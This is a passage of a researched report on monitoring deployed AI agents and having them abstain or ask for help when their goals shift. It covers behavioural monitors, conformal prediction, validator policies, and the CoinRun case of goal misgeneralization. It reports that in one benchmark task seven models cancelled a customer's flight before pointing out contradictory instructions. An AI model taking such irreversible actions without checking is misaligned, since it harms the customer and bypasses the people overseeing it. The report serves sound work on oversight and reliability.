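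The monitor detected between 66% and 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five datasets that contained them. None of the monitors for surprising steps detected slow goal drift, because each step was a plausible continuation of the last. A measure of the whole run's consistency could detect it, but only weakly.

The monitor lost nearly all its accuracy when it was moved to another model. Dubey calibrated it on runs of Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, was 0.527, where guessing gives 0.5. It also raised alarms on 75% of successful runs. After recalibration on Llama's runs, its AUROC was 0.885. A company that replaces the model behind its office agent would therefore have to collect successful runs from the new model and recalibrate the monitor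 before relying on it again.

These experiments concern changes within runs, so they are evidence about goal drift, not goal shift. After a goal shift, such a monitor could flag a successful run on an unfamiliar request as a failure, because it has learned what is normal only from familiar requests.

Dubey had more success with simple programs that check an agent's work against the task. One recalculates a total from the data the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made all the necessary tool calls. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs, while the behavioural monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. The checks also worked on Llama unchanged. But someone has to define a correct result for each kind of task, so new goals require new checks. A program that verifies refund totals cannot check whether a contract amendment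 has the right clauses.

### Grouping tasks by capability

A company whose agent does many tasks may audit each one too few times to detect a problem. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals group tasks by the capability they require, such as summarization or translation.

Their example is a hospital that uses the same language model to summarize patients' stays, draft notes from conversations, and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each kind of document, but too rarely to reveal a pattern in any one. After combining the reports, the hospital discovers that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes all three tasks by shortening the input.

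According to the detection-delay formula, a sequential test at the 5% level needs about 228 audits to detect a rise in a task's error rate from 1% to 3%. Testing the three tasks separately requires that many audits of each, but a combined test needs only about 76 of each if the fault affects all three. Combining the results hides a fault that affects only one task, as in Li's experiment. A hospital would therefore need both kinds of test, with a stricter alarm level for each to keep the total number of false alarms down.

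Kellogg and colleagues propose using automated metrics and judge models to screen the outputs frequently, with people reviewing the flagged cases. Since people would see only those cases, the hospital would also need some random audits to find out what the screening misses. The paper illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical example and reports no trial. Kellogg and colleagues also expect that very high-risk uses will still need human oversight and monitoring of each task.

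Grouping could provide early evidence about a new goal that requires a familiar capability. It is less useful when the difficulty lies in what the user wants. For example, an agent that summarizes accurately may still leave out a detail that a new kind of reader needs.

### Official guidance and what to do after an alarm

No official standard specifies how many outcomes a deployer should audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance, and large-scale impacts. Checking a competence guarantee belongs mainly to functionality, which covers whether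 a system continues to work as intended.

The report found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. Human review is hard to expand as quickly as the use of AI. The report leaves open how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. Neither the report nor the EU's monitoring duties for high-risk systems prescribe a statistical test.

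Developers' published monitoring doesn't fill this gap. Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, a tool Anthropic built to find patterns in how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Anthropic warns that the patterns may not apply to other AI systems, and describes a trade-off between privacy and detail. Such a tool can show that a new kind of request has appeared, but not how often a deployer's agent fails on it.

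Workshop participants also said it was unclear what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests that a company may have to suspend its old guarantees and establish new ones under the changed conditions. Meanwhile, it could switch off the affected feature or send the work to people. An alarm shows that the failure rate is too high but not why, so the company has to check whether the requests, the agent, or the standard its reviewers apply has changed.

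The audits that raised the alarm are not enough for a new guarantee. If the office agent failed on 16.8% of a fresh random sample of 20 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality would give a ceiling of about 44% on its failure rate. Audits that stop at an alarm are also a biased sample, because they end just after a run of failures. To restore a margin of 3.9 points, the company would need another 1,000 audited outcomes from the new mix of requests.

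## Agents that stop or ask for help

An agent that recognizes an unfamiliar situation can stop, decline or ask a person for help instead of acting, which is called abstention. A company can then promise that the agent seldom errs when it acts, rather than that it succeeds on most requests.

Suppose the office agent passes every contract amendment to a clerk.

| | Old mix (70/25/5) | New mix (40/20/40) |
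|---|---|---|
| Requests passed to clerks | 5% | 40% |
| Errors, as a share of all requests | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Errors, as a share of the requests the agent handles | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The sales team's contracts no longer raise the failure rate from 3.2% to 16.8%. They give the clerks eight times as much work instead.

This rule works because the developer already knew that amendments were difficult. An agent that has to find out for itself where to stop must rarely stop on familiar goals and rarely make mistakes on unfamiliar ones. As in testable learning, either requirement is easy to meet on its own.

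### Rejecting individual requests

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned the two demands into a definition called PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the old examples and Q that of the new ones. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. With confidence 1 − δ, it must achieve

share of old requests it rejects + share of new requests it answers wrongly ≤ ε

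The second term is a share of all new requests, including those the learner doesn't answer. A learner that answered 2% of new requests and got every one wrong would have an error of only 2%.

The definition sets no limit on how many new requests the learner may reject, because the old examples may contain no information about any of them. But the share of new requests it rejects can exceed the share of old requests it rejects by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The rule that passes on all amendments rejects 5% of old requests, and the distance is 35%, so it can reject at most 40% of new requests. It rejects exactly 40%.

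The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for other rules that classify the old examples the same way but often classify the new ones differently, and rejects the requests where the results differ. In the late-refund example, the agent would pass late requests to a clerk and keep paying the others. Testable learning, by contrast, accepts or rejects the whole set of new requests.

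Rejectron needs the new requests before it can select which ones to reject. Nearly every classifier makes a few mistakes, and new requests may concentrate on one of them. For example, a spammer who finds one explicit image that gets past a filter can send it thousands of times. Each copy looks harmless by itself, so the requests have to be examined together to detect the suspicious cluster.

The guarantee assumes that the right answers do not change and that some rule in the class gives all of them. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of both old and new requests, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below roughly √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections can affect some groups of people more than others. For example, customers with unusual requests might always have to wait for a clerk.

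### Stopping in the middle of a task

Goel and colleagues extend PQ learning to agents that take many steps. Their learner receives an expert's complete demonstrations from the training environment, and recordings of the same expert in the new environment that show the situations but not the actions. It returns a policy and a rule for when to stop. Completeness means the agent rarely stops in the training environment. Soundness means its expected loss before stopping in the new environment is at most slightly higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

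The learner keeps every policy that matches all the demonstrations, picks one to act, and uses some of the others as validators. The agent continues as long as all the validators would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

For example, suppose the clerks demonstrated only refunds that were on time and below €500. Three policies match everything they did:

- Policy A opens the order, calculates the amount and pays.
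- Policy B does the same, but refuses if the order turns out to be more than 30 days old.
- Policy C does the same as A, but asks a manager for approval if the amount exceeds €500.

The agent follows A, with B and C as validators.

| New request | First disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On time, €80 | None | The agent pays |
| Late, €80 | B would refuse after opening the order | The agent stops before calculating the amount |
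| On time, €900 | C would ask for approval after the calculation | The agent stops before paying |

The agent doesn't need to know which policy the company wants. If the company wants A, the two stops were unnecessary, but if it wants B or C, one of them prevented a wrong payment.

A real class contains far more than three policies, and some of those that match the demonstrations will behave oddly in familiar situations that the demonstrations happened to miss. If all of them were validators, the agent would stop constantly. The recordings from the new environment help the learner choose a small set that is still sufficient. If we draw 20 consistent policies at random from the same pool and call one of them the challenger, then on any recorded run, the chance that the challenger departs from the agent's policy before all the others do is at most one in 20, by symmetry. The minimax theorem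 of game theory then implies that there is a way to draw 19 validators so that, against any consistent policy, including the clerks' own, they react too late on at most 5% of the recorded runs on average.

For policies that don't choose at random, the result is as follows. Let there be N policies, m demonstrations and n recordings, let C be the highest possible cost of a run, and let η be a tolerance that the developer chooses. Apart from a computational error that the developer can make as small as necessary, the limits are

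share of familiar runs in which the agent stops ≤ 2Z/m

excess cost in the new environment ≤ C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

where Z is about 14 ln(N)/η for 95% confidence. If m and n are equal and η is well chosen, both limits shrink roughly in proportion to √(ln N / n).

The number of steps does not appear in this result, for the same reason and under the same conditions as in Foster and colleagues' result on plain imitation. Each run counts as a single outcome, which here is whether a validator disagreed in time. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the run either.

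The data requirements are still large. With a million policies, η at 5%, and a cost of 1 for a failed task, limiting unnecessary stops to 5% takes about 155,000 demonstrations. Limiting the excess failure rate to 10 percentage points takes about 520,000 recordings. If experts vary their actions, the agent has to add up small differences between policies and stop when the total passes a threshold. The amount of data required in the proof then grows with the fifth power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted rate of stops and excess cost. Goel and colleagues prove that it must grow with at least the third power.

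### Goal shift as a change in the starting situation

Goel and colleagues write mainly about changed dynamics, such as a car trained on dry roads that has to drive in a blizzard. But their model also lets the distribution of starting situations change in any way, and this is enough to cover goal shift. If we define

state = (what the agent observes, the goal it has received)

then the goal is part of the first state and stays the same throughout the run. Replacing the old mix of goals S with a new mix T changes only how often each starting state occurs. The theorem therefore applies to the sales team's contracts and even to deletion requests, for which the density ratio is infinite.

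The guarantee does not apply if the right action in a given state changes, as when the company starts to prefer store credit to cash. The developer can avoid this problem by counting the company's standing instructions as part of the goal, so that a new instruction produces a new state.

The more serious obstacle is that longer tasks require recordings of clerks completing the new kinds of request. For a single-step decision, the company needs only the incoming requests, before anyone has handled them. Goel and colleagues argue that such recordings can be cheap, giving the example of public dashcam footage, which shows what drivers saw but not how they steered. But in an office, a program that records the clerks' screens could usually record their clicks too, and the company could then train the agent on the new tasks directly. The recordings also exist only after the goals have changed,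 so they offer no protection on the first day.

The people in the recordings can be different from those who gave the demonstrations. If some policy in the class differs from each group's behaviour in at most a fraction Δ of runs, the guarantee worsens by an amount roughly proportional to √Δ.

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on a simulated moon lander. They used 30 demonstrations in still air, 30 recordings in wind with a stronger initial push, and three validators. With a suitable threshold, the agent almost never handed over control in still air but did so reliably in the wind. The experiment used only one small environment, and the theorem does not directly cover it because they chose the validators with a heuristic.

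### Asking when more than one next step is plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that needs no recordings of experts pursuing new goals. A language model generates four possible next steps for a robot, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option, and KnowNo keeps those whose probability is above a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

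Conformal prediction sets the threshold. Suppose the developer of the office agent has 400 calibration requests, each labeled with the right next step, and wants the right step to be among the remaining options 85% of the time. The developer ranks the requests by the probability the model gave the right step, and uses the 341st highest probability as the threshold. If a new request comes from the same source, its right step is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the chance that it reaches the threshold is at least 341/401, or 85%.

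Suppose the threshold is 20% and a customer writes "please update my contract". The model might assign a probability of 55% to changing the address, 30% to extending the term, and less than 20% to any other option. Two options are above the threshold, so the agent asks the customer which one they mean.

As long as the person answers correctly, the agent can choose wrongly only when the right step is missing from the set. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because a worse model makes the agent ask more questions. The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets. To be 99% confident of reaching 85% with one particular set of 400, the developer has to aim for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest probability the model gave to any right step in the run, so the guarantee again covers whole runs.

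KnowNo was tested on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| Robot | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Share of tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Arm, without help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen robot, without help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

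The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than the target because the guarantee covers the choice of a step, not whether the robot can carry it out. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, 87% of plans were still correct, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time.

The guarantee still depends on the mix of goals. If, for each kind of request, the set omits the right step as often as the office agent originally failed, the new mix raises the overall miss rate from 3.2% to 16.8%, just as it raised the failure rate. Changes to the agent can also undermine the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the numerical precision and randomness settings could invalidate the calibration of eight small language models even when the tasks stayed the same.

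Some changes do less damage. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) calibrated a planner on simulated rooms with keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 tasks in a miniature street with cars and fire hydrants. The planner produced correct plans 98.1% of the time, against a target of 95%. The objects and layouts were new, but the four types of task, such as putting one object next to another, were the same.

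### Adjusting the threshold during use

If the agent learns the right answer after each request, it can adjust its threshold as the goals change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the error level αₜ that the method uses for the next request:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the right answer was missing from the set and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger and leads to more questions. Each success raises αₜ slightly.

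This rule needs no assumptions about how the requests change. If αₜ falls below zero, the set contains every option and the method cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. The total adjustment therefore stays bounded, and after T requests the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a target and starting level of 5% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, this limit is about 19 percentage points after 1,000 requests and 1.9 points after 10,000. An office agent with 200 requests a week would need almost a year to reach 10,000 requests. A step size of 0.05 would lower the limit to 2 points after 1,000 requests, but a single miss would then cut αₜ from 5% to 0.25%, and the agent would ask about almost everything for a while.

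The guarantee applies to the long-run average error rate, not to any particular request. If amendments make up 5% of requests, an agent could miss the right step on every amendment and still meet a 5% target. Later work addresses errors over shorter periods, but not separately for each kind of request. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) keeps the error rate near the target over any local period. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reacts faster, but its guarantee is again for the long run. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies the additional error that requiring long-run coverage can cause.

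Most agents don't find out the right answer after each request. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to robots that find it out only when a person steps in. Its rule divides each adjustment by the probability of receiving feedback, so rare corrections count for more. In a simulation, a robot moved a cup to the place its expert preferred, and the expert chose a new place in the fifth round. In that round, the share of steps the expert took rose from about 20% to 60%. With an older method, which asks for help when several trained policies disagree, the share stayed near 30%.

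This is a change in what counts as success, which the theorems on selective imitation do not cover. The robot could detect it because the simulated expert intervened at random in 20% of steps, however confident the robot was. But in the round when the expert's preference changed, the robot's predicted range missed the right action up to 40% of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds over the long run, whereas robots are usually deployed for a limited time.

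### Too many questions and careless answers

An agent that asks for help at every step saves no work, and the small language model that Wang and colleagues used did this before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its questions to 12.7% of steps, and a training method that also penalizes sets with more than one option reduced them to 9.7%. Even then, the planner completed only about half of the tasks without any help, because each task has many steps and could need help at any of them. Lowering the target from 95% to 85% reduced questions to 1% of steps.

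Frequent questions also make people less careful, but KnowNo's guarantee assumes that they answer correctly. Suppose the office agent suggests a solution for each amendment and asks a clerk to approve it. Under the new mix, amendments are 40% of requests and the suggestion is wrong for 40% of them. If the clerk approves half of the suggestions without looking, 8% of all requests fail for this reason, in addition to the 0.8% from refunds and address changes.

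People can give poor answers even when they are paying attention. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people worked with agents on planning tasks such as assigning nurses. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. Experiments with simulated helpers can therefore greatly overstate the value of asking. The agents' questions were also poorly targeted, uncovering 39% to 52% of the facts that affected the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that did not.

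### Stopping too late

Some tasks are worse half done than not started. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single flaw, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

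On average, the models completed 80.6% of the sound tasks but correctly abstained on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. When the agent could discover the flaw only during the task, 74% of failures came after the flaw had appeared in a tool's output. Stronger models have appeared since, but they may not be better at abstaining. Across successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models, results on the sound tasks improved while abstention got worse.

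Goel and colleagues' basic definition doesn't cover what happens after the agent stops, so they also study a stricter measure that adds the losses incurred while an expert finishes the task. If the agent has emailed a contract to the wrong customer, the resulting harm counts even though a clerk has taken over. Their method can limit these losses too, because it keeps the agent's behaviour close to the expert's until the agent stops. The expert then usually takes over in a situation they might have reached themselves.

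When nobody can take over, the agent needs a safe alternative. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Huang, Sharma and colleagues simulated a car that could not go slower than 20 metres per second. It switched from a fast policy to a cautious one whenever its adjusted prediction indicated danger. In 40-second drives at speeds beyond those in training, up to 40 metres per second, the car avoided a collision for an average of 19.4 seconds with the fast policy alone and 37.8 seconds with switching. The guarantee assumes that errors eventually become rare enough if the car stays cautious for long enough. An office agent could save a draft instead of sending it, but it has no cautious way to cancel a contract.

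### When the agent has no doubts

Validators cannot help if they are all wrong in the same way. If every policy in the office agent's class ignores the date of a refund request, no validator disagrees, and the agent pays late requests even at the strict company. Goel and colleagues' more general guarantee includes a term, Δ, for this error, but measuring Δ, like measuring λ, requires checked decisions on the new requests. KnowNo has the same weakness, because if the model gives 97% to the wrong step, that step is the only option left in the set.

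*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training, so the agent learned to run to the right. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place and the agent often ran past it. The researchers let the agent ask a mentor what to do next. The mentor was a second agent that had trained on the test levels. They compared several rules for when to ask, each on 1,000 levels.

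Asking for help improved results under every rule for when to ask. But when the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any rule based on this uncertainty, and about as well as rules based on unusual observations.

Trinh and colleagues trained two rules on the test levels themselves to find out how much better a rule could be. Both did far better than asking at random. The rule given the game's images had the agent ask for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The rule given only the agent's internal representation had it ask less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent had no internal representation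 of the coin, since it had never needed one to earn its reward.

The CoinRun agent may have contained nothing for a monitor to find, unlike the robots whose internal activity identified the object in their instructions. It was a small agent in a single game, and larger models may represent far more of what they see. A company that cannot rule out this kind of error can have its office agent pass a random share of requests to a clerk, including those it is confident about.
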